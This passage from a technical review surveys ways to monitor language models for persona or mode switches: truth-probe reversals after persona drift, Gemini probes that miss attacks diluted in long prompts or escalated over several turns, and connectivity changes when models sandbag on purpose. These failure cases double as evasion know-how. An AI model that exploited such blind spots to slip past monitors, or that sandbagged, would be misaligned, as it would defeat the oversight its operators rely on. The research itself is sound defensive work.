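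Capping ran from the start of each conversation, so it prevented drift and did not test whether the axis keeps its meaning after drift. A second experiment in *Where is the Mind?* came closer to testing this by editing Qwen's stored activations after it had drifted. The researchers moved the activations for its earlier replies along the axis by about 15 percent and left the text unchanged. They then asked each version of the model who it was ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. In this one conversation, the axis still controlled the persona after the switch. The edit affected the new answers through the attention heads, but the edit itself changed the level of activity along one direction.

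### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The main objection to fixed directions comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They studied a direction for factuality, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, some generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and some on the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. At various points in a conversation, they added a question with the answer "Yes" or "No" already filled in and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This let them compare the activations for the right and wrong answers, regardless of which one the model would have given.

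A linear classifier trained on the generic questions supplied the direction. If φ(*q*, *a*) is its score for answer *a* to question *q*, with higher scores for answers that look factual, the margin over a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where *a*<sup>+</sup> is the right answer and *a*<sup>−</sup> the wrong one. The margin is positive if the direction separates the answers correctly and negative if it ranks them the wrong way round.

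The margin turned negative, even on generic questions, after the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. The direction might have represented the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to find a direction that still separated true answers from false ones under that prompt.

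They then replayed two written conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, but on questions about the topic it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
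|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, but it was much weaker after the model had told a science-fiction story. When the model played both sides of a scripted debate, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing and need not reflect a lasting change in what it knows. For a detector, the debate is useful because the role changes at known points and activity along the direction changes within a turn.

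Steering along a direction can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer and pushed the activations towards "Yes". With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say no. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as intended, so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

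The study covered few conversations and tested factuality and ethics, not the Assistant Axis. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, which suggests that larger models may be more prone to them. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other studies in which representations reorganise as the context grows.

### When the failure is itself a sign

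These reversals are a problem for anyone who monitors a model with a fixed direction. Suppose a probe raises an alarm whenever the model asserts something that scores as false. After the chakras conversation, the false claims score as true, so the probe raises no alarm just when one would be most useful. But the reversal happened because the model had taken on a role, so an observer who could detect the reversal would have good evidence of a mode switch.

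In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, worked out from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict this from activations. They then filled in replies that carried out harmful requests and matched harmless ones. On the probe, the harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher under an "evil" persona. A comparison probe that used a separate model's embeddings of the same text gave gaps of −3.23 and −1.01 under the same two personas. Because this gap shrank without changing sign, the wording alone does not easily explain the reversal.

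The preference direction still weakly tracked what the current persona preferred. The evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15, but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. The probe would have failed if an operator had treated a low score as a sign of harm, but the reversed gap was useful evidence that the persona had changed.

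To detect a reversal, however, an observer needs statements already known to be true or false. The projection of an ordinary reply does not show whether the direction still scores true statements as true. The observer could copy the conversation at intervals, as Ding and colleagues did, and run test statements through the copy. Each check adds computation, and the observer would have to guess which topics the new mode affects, because generic facts would have missed both of the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in the long conversations.

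*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a truth probe can score below chance even when the model still distinguishes true from false, because the probe's training data may not have separated the true answer from the answer the situation called for. It recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts when labels are available, and reporting results for one frozen direction alongside probes refitted in each condition. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the linear information may be gone.

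A probe's score also depends on the token at which it is read. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe read at the last token of a statement scored only about 0.6 on characters who assert falsehoods, where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of probe scored about 0.9 when the researchers read it at the marker that ends the turn. Some apparent changes in a direction may therefore come from reading it at the wrong token.

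Some changes of character also affect a truth probe more than others. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared historical role-play with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Truth representations shifted much more in the misaligned models. Someone relying on reversals of a truth direction could therefore miss a convincing but shallow role.

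### Short training texts and long contexts

Even when a direction keeps its meaning, a monitor has to combine thousands of readings into one decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this problem at Google DeepMind, and the results informed probes that now run on Gemini. Those probes are built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not mode switches, but the same problem arises in any monitor of long contexts.

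The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activity at each token and averages the results over the prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging hides attacks in long prompts because a request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up one part in 4,500 of the average, so even a very high score on those tokens barely changes it. A switch near the end of a long agent run would also have little effect on a whole-run average.

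Kramár and colleagues tried several remedies. An *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the many irrelevant tokens still dilute the result. Other probes use the highest score from any single token or short stretch of tokens in the prompt.

| Detector | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
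| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token for each attention head of the probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Taking the maximum fixes the dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. A 20-head variant of the single-token method flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. Averaging within ten-token windows before taking the maximum avoided most of these errors. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and passing the other prompts, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination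 had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

The chosen ten-token probe did worse on attacks that start harmlessly and escalate over several turns. These conversations resemble gradual drift more than the long prompts do. The probe missed 26 percent of these attacks, compared with 63 percent for the simple average and 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text.

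### The path of the hidden state

Some detectors measure how the activation vector, or hidden state, moves instead of reading it along a fixed direction. An early example, *Get my drift?* (2024), compared a model's activations for the user's task alone with those after it had also processed outside text. A linear probe on the difference detected instructions hidden in the added text. The probe still needed training examples, but subtracting the task-only activations removed part of what the two sets had in common.

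*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the hidden states of consecutive tokens, gives more weight to the layers that change the current token most, and averages the result over the response. In reasoning models, larger average distances were associated with correct answers, especially in mathematics. The relation was weaker in other models and on questions that depend mainly on recall. Response length was also a strong predictor, but in the one case they checked, the distance measure still helped among responses of similar length.

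Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, follow the path from turn to turn. They take one hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* at the end of each user message and compute the *curvature*, the cosine of the angle between two successive moves:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{(h_t-h_{t-1})\cdot(h_{t-1}-h_{t-2})}{\lVert h_t-h_{t-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-1}-h_{t-2}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the state keeps moving in the same direction, and −1 means it turns straight back. Failed runs had lower average values than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. Liang and colleagues interpret negative values as reversals in the model's reasoning. But a negative value alone does not show that the model changed course. States that scatter at random around a fixed point would also give about −0.5, because the state usually moves back after moving away from the centre.

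Their other measure is the *variance slope*, which tracks whether the states visited so far spread out or bunch together as the conversation continues. Successful runs spread out more in all six combinations, though the difference was not statistically significant in the two that involved airline bookings. Failed runs tend to be longer, which can distort measures of a path, so the researchers compared runs turn by turn.

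They then used the measures to decide when an agent should reason at length before acting. Success on simulated customer-service tasks rose from 24.1 percent with no extended reasoning to 39.6 percent. This gain overstates the path's contribution, because the higher figure uses the better of the two measures in each of four settings, and extended reasoning at every turn already achieved 35.3 percent on average. The variance trigger also fired when the slope was high, which is the pattern of successful runs, so it is very unlikely to have worked by detecting imminent failure.

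The variance slope is partly a second-order measure because it is built from squared deviations. It sums the variances of the hidden state's entries but ignores the covariances between them. A connectivity detector would use those covariances, so the variance slope is a natural baseline for comparison. If the variance slope detects mode switches just as well, the covariances do not improve detection.

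### The bar for a connectivity detector

None of these studies measured how many tokens pass between a labelled mode switch and an alarm, so there is no published detection delay to compare connectivity against. A fair comparison would have to run both kinds of detector on the same switches. This could be a demanding test for connectivity, because the Gemini probes use ten-token windows. A first-order score can be useful over ten tokens, but a correlation computed from so few is very imprecise.

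The first-order baselines should include several persona components as well as the Assistant Axis, because they would cover changes that one axis misses and require only a few more weighted sums per token. Comparison with a classifier that reads the text would show how much of the signal requires activations, and comparison with the path measures would show how much requires correlations. All detectors should be trained on the same conversations, with the same range of window choices, and tested on changes of topic without a change of mode. Connectivity would have to outperform all of these baselines.

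A connectivity measure has the best chance with reversals like the one Gilg and colleagues found. Readings for harmfulness and preference should tend to move in opposite directions under the assistant persona and rise together under the evil persona. The correlation between them would change sign even if both readings stayed within their usual ranges, and the observer would not need test statements with known answers. But the conversation would have to contain both harmful and harmless material within the window, and a persona direction might already have detected the switch.

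## Functional connectivity between parts of a language model

The second step in the case for a detector is that a change of mode alters how a model's parts vary together. The probe readings that reversed under the "evil" persona suggest that this can happen, but that experiment did not measure connectivity. The simplest test is to compute connectivity once for each whole text or condition and compare the results. If connectivity computed from all the data does not distinguish two modes, tracking it from moment to moment is unlikely to do so.

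### How researchers build a connectivity matrix

A connectivity matrix has one row and one column for each part of the model, and each cell holds the dependence between two parts. To build one, a researcher chooses the parts (called *nodes*), a signal that represents each node's activity, and a measure of dependence.

Zheng and colleagues use the entries of one layer's hidden state as nodes, which gives 768 nodes in the smallest GPT-2 model. Li and colleagues use attention heads from every layer. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses the units of a *transcoder*, an extra network that imitates an MLP layer using many units, few of which are active at once. These units are usually easier to interpret than single entries of the hidden state. But each layer has 16,384 of them, or about 134 million pairs, and a monitor would have to estimate the connectivity of every pair or decide in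 advance which pairs matter.

Li and colleagues keep only the length of a head's output, so two heads can correlate perfectly while writing unrelated information, as long as they write most strongly at the same tokens. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) keep the whole output vector in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use each head's *query* vector, which determines what the head looks for in earlier tokens, in *Looking Inside LLMs*.

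Pearson correlation works only for pairs of numbers, so both studies use *canonical correlation analysis* to compare vectors. This method finds a weighted sum of the entries in one head's vector and a weighted sum of those in the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variant in these studies, SVCCA, first discards directions in which a head's vectors hardly vary.

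The studies also differ in what they count as one observation. Zheng and colleagues use a token, so each matrix describes one text, while Niyigaba and colleagues use a question, so the matrix describes how heads vary from question to question. Two heads that both respond to the subject of a question would correlate across questions, even if unrelated from token to token within an answer. To follow a single conversation, connectivity would have to be measured across tokens.

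| Study | Nodes | Signal | Dependence | Observations behind one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Entries of one layer's hidden state | Activation | Pearson correlation | 256 to 1,024 tokens of one text |
| Li and colleagues | Attention heads | Length of the output vector | Pearson correlation | About 50,000 or 100,000 tokens from many texts |
| *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* | Transcoder units | Activity of the unit | Co-activation | 1 million tokens |
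| Niyigaba and colleagues | Attention heads | Output vector at the last token of the prompt | Canonical correlations | 400 questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Query vector, averaged over the answer | Canonical correlations | A sample of questions |

Huang and colleagues found that models with better reasoning performance had a more "small-world" network, in which heads form tight clusters but short paths still connect the clusters. The same held across training checkpoints of one model, Pythia-6.9B. Both findings compare different sets of weights, so they don't show whether connectivity changes when a model with fixed weights changes its behaviour.

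### Attention weights and wiring

Functional connectivity describes relationships between heads, and is easy to confuse with attention, which relates tokens within a single head. At each token, an attention head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the tokens so far, and these weights show where the head reads from. A head's output depends on what it reads as well as where, so two heads can keep the same attention patterns while the correlation between their outputs changes.

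Functional connectivity also differs from the model's wiring, which Li and colleagues compute from the weights alone. Each head has one matrix, *W*<sub>OV</sub>, that turns what it reads into what it writes, and another, *W*<sub>QK</sub>, that determines which tokens it attends to. If head *A* is in an earlier layer than head *B*, one measure of how strongly *A* can affect where *B* looks is

$$SC_Q(A \to B) = \lVert W_{OV}^{A}\, W_{QK}^{B} \rVert_F$$

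The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is large if *A* writes mainly in directions that *B* uses to choose tokens. Li and colleagues calculate two similar values, one for *A*'s effect on how *B* recognises relevant tokens and one for its effect on what *B* copies from them, and add all three.

This wiring can't reveal a mode switch because it is set by the weights, which don't change during a conversation. It is also a poor predictor of which heads will be active together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between wiring strength and functional connectivity over all forward pairs of heads was only 0.075. It was 0.17 in the first third of the layers and 0.01 in the last. In GPT-2 Small, the overall correlation was −0.03. The wiring shows what one head could pass to another, but how much of that capacity the model uses depends on the text, so functional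 connectivity could change between modes.

### Predicting a model's performance from connectivity

Zheng and colleagues offer the best evidence that connectivity within a single text carries information. They computed a correlation matrix for each of about 10,000 texts and trained a probe to predict the model's *perplexity* on each text from its matrix alone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

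For GPT-2, a probe on the correlations explained about 91 percent of the variance in perplexity on texts not used to train it (*R*² = 0.9057). A probe on activations explained about 40 percent (0.3987). An earlier version of the paper, which used a different type of probe, reported an *R*² of 0.85 for connectivity. In that version, connectivity also explained between 71 and 92 percent of the variance in six larger models, with 2.8 to 14 billion parameters, even after the researchers discarded at least 90 percent of the connections.

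How strongly the gap between 91 and 40 percent supports second-order signals depends on the activation baseline. The paper does not explain how it condensed the activations of a whole text into one input, though a caption refers to "average activation". If the baseline was the mean, the probe received 768 numbers per text, compared with 294,528 distinct correlations. A mean also discards all variation within the text, so it would miss a change like the one in the earlier two-channel example.

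A mean vector is therefore a weak rival. A better one follows from the formula for the correlation. If *z<sub>i,t</sub>* is node *i*'s activation at token *t*, after subtracting the node's average over the text and dividing by its standard deviation, then the correlation between two nodes is the average over tokens of *z<sub>i,t</sub>* *z<sub>j,t</sub>*. A linear probe that gives each correlation a weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* therefore computes

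$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, r_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, z_{i,t}\, z_{j,t}\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is a score for a single token. So a linear probe on connectivity is equivalent to scoring each token separately and averaging the scores, and shuffling the tokens' activations would not change the result. Perplexity is also based on an average over tokens, in its case of how poorly the model predicted each one. A probe that scores every token is very likely to beat one that uses only the mean activation.

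A fair baseline would score each token from its activations, with and without products of pairs of activations, and then average the scores. If simple weighted sums performed much worse than the version with products, the dependence between nodes would matter. The version with products would still be second-order, but it could produce a score at every token if the monitor took the averages and standard deviations from earlier text. The individual variances of the 768 entries would be another useful baseline because, like functional connectivity, they respond to variation within a text, but they ignore how entries vary together.

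Text length could also contribute to the result. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and shorter texts tend to have higher perplexity because models usually predict the first tokens of a text worst, when there is the least context. Correlations estimated from fewer tokens also scatter more widely. A probe could therefore estimate length from the scatter and use it to partly predict perplexity. Predicting perplexity from length alone would show how much this matters.

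### True answers, false answers and subjects

Zheng and colleagues also compared true and false answers, a contrast closer to a difference in mode than perplexity is. They attached true and false answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to make 5,918 texts. A probe on connectivity distinguished true from false answers up to 9.73 percentage points more accurately than the baselines, which included a probe on the activations at the last token. The last-token probe is a stronger baseline than a mean because the last token can draw on the whole text through attention.

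They describe this as detecting hallucination, but the models were reading answers that somebody else had written. The true and false texts also differ in wording, so a classifier could partly tell them apart without any access to the model. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that process both images and text, and included two baselines of this kind. The one that used an average of standard word embeddings was right about 65 percent of the time, and the one that used only the length of the text was right 50 to 64 percent of the time. Connectivity reached 79 to 91 percent, so it carried more information than these surface features, but He and colleagues did not compare it with a probe on activations in this test.

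Zheng and colleagues also measured whether the matrices for true answers resemble each other more than they resemble those for false answers. Their index adds together the average similarity within each of the two groups, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. It was positive for more than 80 percent of questions. As written, though, the formula includes each matrix's perfect correlation with itself in the within-group averages. With only about seven answers per question, this would push the index above zero even if the matrices for true and false answers did not differ systematically.

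The clearest differences found in connectivity were between questions on different subjects. A linear probe on the connectivity of Qwen2.5-0.5B identified which of ten subjects a question came from, and was on average 9.39 percentage points more accurate than a probe on activations. This supports the idea that connectivity depends on what the model is doing. It also means a detector could mistake a change of subject for a mode switch, because connectivity changes with the subject.

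These differences are small compared with the pattern that all the texts share. The average matrices for any two subjects correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other and below 0.95 with law. Of the 50 most strongly connected entries, nearly 40 were among the top 50 in every text. When the researchers set the most connected 1 percent of entries in a middle layer to zero, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 45 to 70 percent, while zeroing random entries reduced it by less than 1 percent. But a connection that is strong in every text can't distinguish one mode from another, even if the model depends on it, so a detector would have to find a small deviation from a stable background.

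The deviation may also be hard to find in a short text. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used *independent component analysis*, a common brain-imaging method, instead of pairwise correlations. This method treats the recorded series as mixtures of a few independent sources and estimates which nodes take part in each. They extracted ten template networks from 100 texts, then looked for similar networks in individual texts about news, general knowledge, mathematics and code. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B.

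Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models also have such networks but divide their work among more of them, so that ten components are too few, and that extracting more would require longer series. If so, the models that most need monitoring may also require the most text per estimate.

### Groups of heads in Llama and GPT-2

Li and colleagues tested whether connectivity between heads reflects organisation already known from other evidence. They used two versions of the measure, a raw version that correlates the lengths of the heads' outputs and a partial version that first removes the part of each head's signal that the length of the residual stream at that token can predict. All heads read from the stream, so their signals may rise and fall together for that reason alone. One number per token can capture only part of this shared input, and whether removing it is sound is a separate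 question.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads come in groups of four. Each head has its own query matrix, but the four share key and value matrices. Over about 50,000 tokens, the average absolute correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. None of 10,000 random regroupings produced such a large gap. A clustering algorithm that was not given the groups put an average of 79.5 percent of a group's heads in the same cluster, compared with 68.5 percent by chance.

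This shows that correlated output lengths can reveal real structure in a model. But the groups are part of the architecture and stay the same in every conversation, so the test doesn't show whether connectivity changes with the model's mode.

The second test used a circuit in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had mapped through experiments on the model. The circuit identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people, and its 26 heads have seven roles. Li and colleagues computed connectivity on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without selecting sentences of this kind, and checked whether heads with the same role fell into the same cluster. They used two scores. *Purity* is the share of heads that belong to the main cluster for their role. *Normalised mutual information* is also higher when heads with different roles are in different clusters, and runs from 0 for unrelated groupings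 to 1 for identical ones.

| | Raw version | Partial version | Model with random weights | Shuffled role labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |

The model with random weights has the same architecture and was run on the same text, so the improvement over it must come from training. Shuffling the role labels gives a better estimate of chance, because it keeps the trained model's clusters. The clusters' recovery of the roles was partial but statistically significant. They placed 21 or 22 of the 26 heads with the other heads in their role, compared with about 17 when the labels were shuffled.

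Li and colleagues note that their functional connectivity cannot distinguish a direct interaction from a shared influence, and that it omits the MLP layers, which do much of a transformer's computation. They also present the work as a validation on known structure and leave the discovery of new structure to future work. A further limit for detecting mode switches is that any differences between modes would average out if the pooled texts put the model in more than one mode.

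### Connectivity when a model underperforms on purpose

Niyigaba and colleagues' study of sandbagging provides the closest evidence for the second step. They gave four models the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, under two prompts. In one prompt they told the model to answer correctly, and in the other they gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions.

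For each of 400 questions, they recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They then converted the canonical correlations *ρ<sub>r</sub>* between each pair of heads into one number:

$$S_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\log\left(1-\rho_{ij,r}^2\right)$$

The sum gives extra weight to strong correlations. A correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83, while one of 0.3 contributes 0.05. Only the strongest 25 percent of pairs counted as connections.

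They then divided the heads into *communities*, groups whose members connect more with each other than with other heads. They formed the communities using honest answers to a separate set of 400 questions, then kept them fixed. For each head, they calculated the fraction of all other heads that are both in its community and connected to it. Their main measure is the average of this fraction over all heads. To check that the result did not depend on how they formed the communities, they repeated the analysis with four different algorithms.

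The measure fell under sandbagging in all 16 combinations of model and algorithm, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Some of this could have come from the change in wording, so the experiment also included a second honest prompt that paraphrased the first. The paraphrase changed the measure by at most 0.24 points, and sometimes increased it.

| Model | Honest, first algorithm | Sandbagging, first algorithm | Change under sandbagging, all four algorithms | Change under honest paraphrase, all four algorithms |
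|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 7.02% | 5.94% | −1.66 to −1.08 | −0.24 to −0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15% | 4.74% | −0.70 to −0.31 | −0.08 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.79% | 5.10% | −1.27 to −0.69 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44% | 5.93% | −0.55 to −0.50 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The changes look small partly because the measure is small. Connectivity within communities fell by about 6 to 18 percent from its value in the honest condition. Both networks have the same number of connections by design, so connections lost within communities must reappear between them. Sandbagging therefore redistributed the strongest connections, but the study does not show that it weakened connectivity overall.

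The 16 comparisons are not fully independent, because the four algorithms divide up the same network in different ways. The result is effectively that connectivity fell in all four models. It also held when the researchers replaced their measure of dependence with two others, so it is less likely to be an artifact of canonical correlations.

### What moved connectivity and what did not

Niyigaba and colleagues tried five more prompts on Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B. One asked the model to be a knowledgeable teacher, one described the question as part of a practice quiz, and one told the model to compare the options carefully. Another told it to answer at random, and the last told it to refuse to answer. None changed the measure by more than 0.21 points, whereas it dropped by 0.31 to 1.66 points under sandbagging.

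This makes it less likely that just any unusual instruction would cause the drop. But it also counts against using connectivity as a general detector of mode switches. An assistant that refuses every question or answers at random behaves very differently from one that tries to be correct, yet the connectivity hardly changed. The persona prompt is less informative, because a helpful teacher is close to the usual assistant and would presumably give the same answers. A demon or ghost persona would have been a harder test. The measure also averages over all heads, so a persona could change particular connections without changing the average.

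Sandbagging may stand out because of the computation it requires. To answer wrongly more often than chance, a model has to work out the right answer and then avoid it, whereas a random answer or a refusal requires neither step. If so, connectivity would reflect this way of processing a question, and goals that don't need the extra step might not produce a similar change. A prompt that described the same incentive but told the model to answer correctly anyway would help separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the text that induces it.

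The heads that lost the most connections within their community seem to be involved in sandbagging. When the researchers set these heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt, accuracy under sandbagging rose from about 24 to 53 percent in Mistral and from about 27 to 65 percent in Qwen. Removing the same number of random heads did not raise accuracy. Across all models and algorithms, the same kind of intervention lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

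Niyigaba and colleagues say that their methods do not establish a causal relationship between the networks and sandbagging. Setting a head to zero removes its whole contribution, so the experiment shows that the head matters but doesn't show whether its correlations matter. Three measures of dependence also selected different sets of heads, and zeroing each set recovered some of Mistral's suppressed performance.

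The main limit for a runtime detector is that the study needs 400 questions to estimate each network. The study shows that connectivity differs between two conditions, but the model was in one condition or the other from the start of every prompt, so the results do not show that connectivity changes during a conversation. One long answer would provide only one observation of the kind the study uses, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

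An observer could get around this by copying the conversation at intervals and asking each copy the same 400 questions, but the answers would then reveal the change more directly than connectivity would. When sandbagging, Mistral scored about as well as random guessing among four options, so an observer with a good score from earlier in the conversation would notice the drop without looking at activations. The study was designed to recover suppressed ability and does not test whether connectivity detects sandbagging better than a linear probe.

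### Changing the task while the text stays the same

In all these comparisons, the model read different text in each condition. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) avoided this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, although they measured causal influence instead of correlation. Their prompts listed three facts about a tiny network, such as whether A links to B. The model then had to answer a question about these facts, and different instructions made different facts relevant.

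To measure influence, they pushed the output of one head up and then down along a fixed direction and recorded how a later head responded. If *z<sub>j</sub>*<sup>+</sup> and *z<sub>j</sub>*<sup>−</sup> are the later head's responses to pushes of size *δ*, the influence of head *i* on head *j* is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+}-z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Because the researchers change the first head themselves, this measure can't be confounded by a third component that drives both heads, as a correlation can. The effect may still pass through other components before it reaches the second head.

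The first test changed only the instruction, from checking for a path through B to checking for a direct link from A to C. In all five models, this changed how strongly the same few components influenced one another. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on another more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, while its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The facts were the same under both instructions, so a change in subject matter can't explain these differences.

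They then kept the instruction fixed as well. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they took the average difference in activations between the instructions "read fact 1" and "read fact 2" and added it to the residual stream at an early layer. The models then read fact 2, even though the prompt still asked for fact 1. The same later heads responded to different facts and influenced other components differently. The researchers checked this by using small perturbations to predict how a later head would respond when a fact changed. In Gemma, predictions based on the model's current state, edited or unedited, had 53.6 percent less squared error than predictions that averaged the two states. In Qwen, they had only 5.0 percent less.

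This is good evidence that relations between components can depend on a model's internal state even when the text is identical. It is less direct evidence that a connectivity detector would work, because a task that lasts for one answer is not a mode, and a change in influence may not visibly change the correlation. For example, if the first head barely varies in a given text, its influence on the second will hardly show in the correlation.

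The same approach could test the second step for personas. Researchers could replay one fixed transcript with and without steering the model towards another character, and compare the correlations across tokens. Adding the same vector at every token shifts each entry of the residual stream by a constant, which does not affect a correlation. Correlations at the steered layer would therefore stay the same, and any change would have to arise in later layers. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of that change comes from disturbing the model in any direction. If steering towards a persona changed the later correlations no more than the random vectors did, that persona would be a first-order change in those components, and a connectivity detector that monitored them would not detect it.

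## Methods for following connectivity through time

The sandbagging study compared two connectivity matrices, each built from hundreds of separate questions. To detect a switch while a model is running, a monitor needs a connectivity measure that it can update as the text grows. Brain-imaging researchers have developed several methods for this, which differ in how much data they need, how quickly they respond and what they assume about the states they detect. Some track only the level of activity, although researchers usually classify them as dynamic connectivity methods too.

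### Sliding windows and recurring states

The most common method is *sliding-window correlation*, which Preti, Bolton and Van De Ville describe in *The dynamic functional connectome*. The researcher chooses a window of *W* observations and computes the Pearson correlation between every pair of series within it, then moves the window along by a fixed step and repeats the calculation until the end of the recording. With *N* series, each window gives *N*(*N* − 1)/2 correlations, or about half a million for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

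A monitor could update these correlations with little computation. When a token arrives, it adds that token's products to its running sums and subtracts those of the token that leaves the window. This takes a few million operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion to process the token.

Half a million curves are hard to interpret, so researchers often group the windows with *k-means clustering*. The algorithm treats each window's correlations as a point in a space with a dimension for every pair. It starts with *K* provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each final centre is a typical pattern of connectivity, called a state. A switch appears wherever consecutive windows are assigned to different states.

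Clustering assumes that a small number of patterns recur and that only one is active at a time. The researcher also has to choose *K*. A monitor would need to learn the cluster centres from earlier conversations, since it can't cluster text that hasn't been written yet. It would then assign every new window to the nearest known state, even if the model had entered an unfamiliar mode, so it would need a separate rule for windows far from every centre.

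Recommended windows for brain scans range from 20 to 100 seconds, according to *Targeted Time‐Varying Functional Connectivity*. Seconds do not convert to tokens at a fixed rate, but the number of observations per window gives a rough guide. Torabi, Mitsis and Poline (2024), in *On the variability of dynamic functional connectivity assessment methods*, used windows of 44 seconds, or about 60 images. With one observation per token, a window of 60 would cover about 45 words. With one per sentence, it would cover about 1,200 tokens, assuming 20 tokens per sentence. With one per turn, it would be longer than most conversations, including the 15-turn ones that Lu and colleagues studied, though a long agent run could fill it many times.

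Preti and colleagues set the minimum window length to that of the slowest cycle left in the data after filtering, because shorter windows can produce false changes in connectivity. Activations have no natural maximum cycle length, since a topic can last for thousands of tokens. To apply the rule with a 256-token window, a researcher would first have to filter out cycles longer than 256 tokens.

### How far a window lags behind a switch

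Suppose that the correlation between two heads jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 while their means and variances stay constant, and that a monitor computes the correlation over the latest 256 tokens. After *k* tokens in the new mode, the window still contains 256 − *k* tokens from the old one. The expected correlation is therefore about

$$r(k) = \frac{(256-k)\times 0.2 + k\times 0.6}{256} = 0.2 + \frac{0.4k}{256}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 256$$

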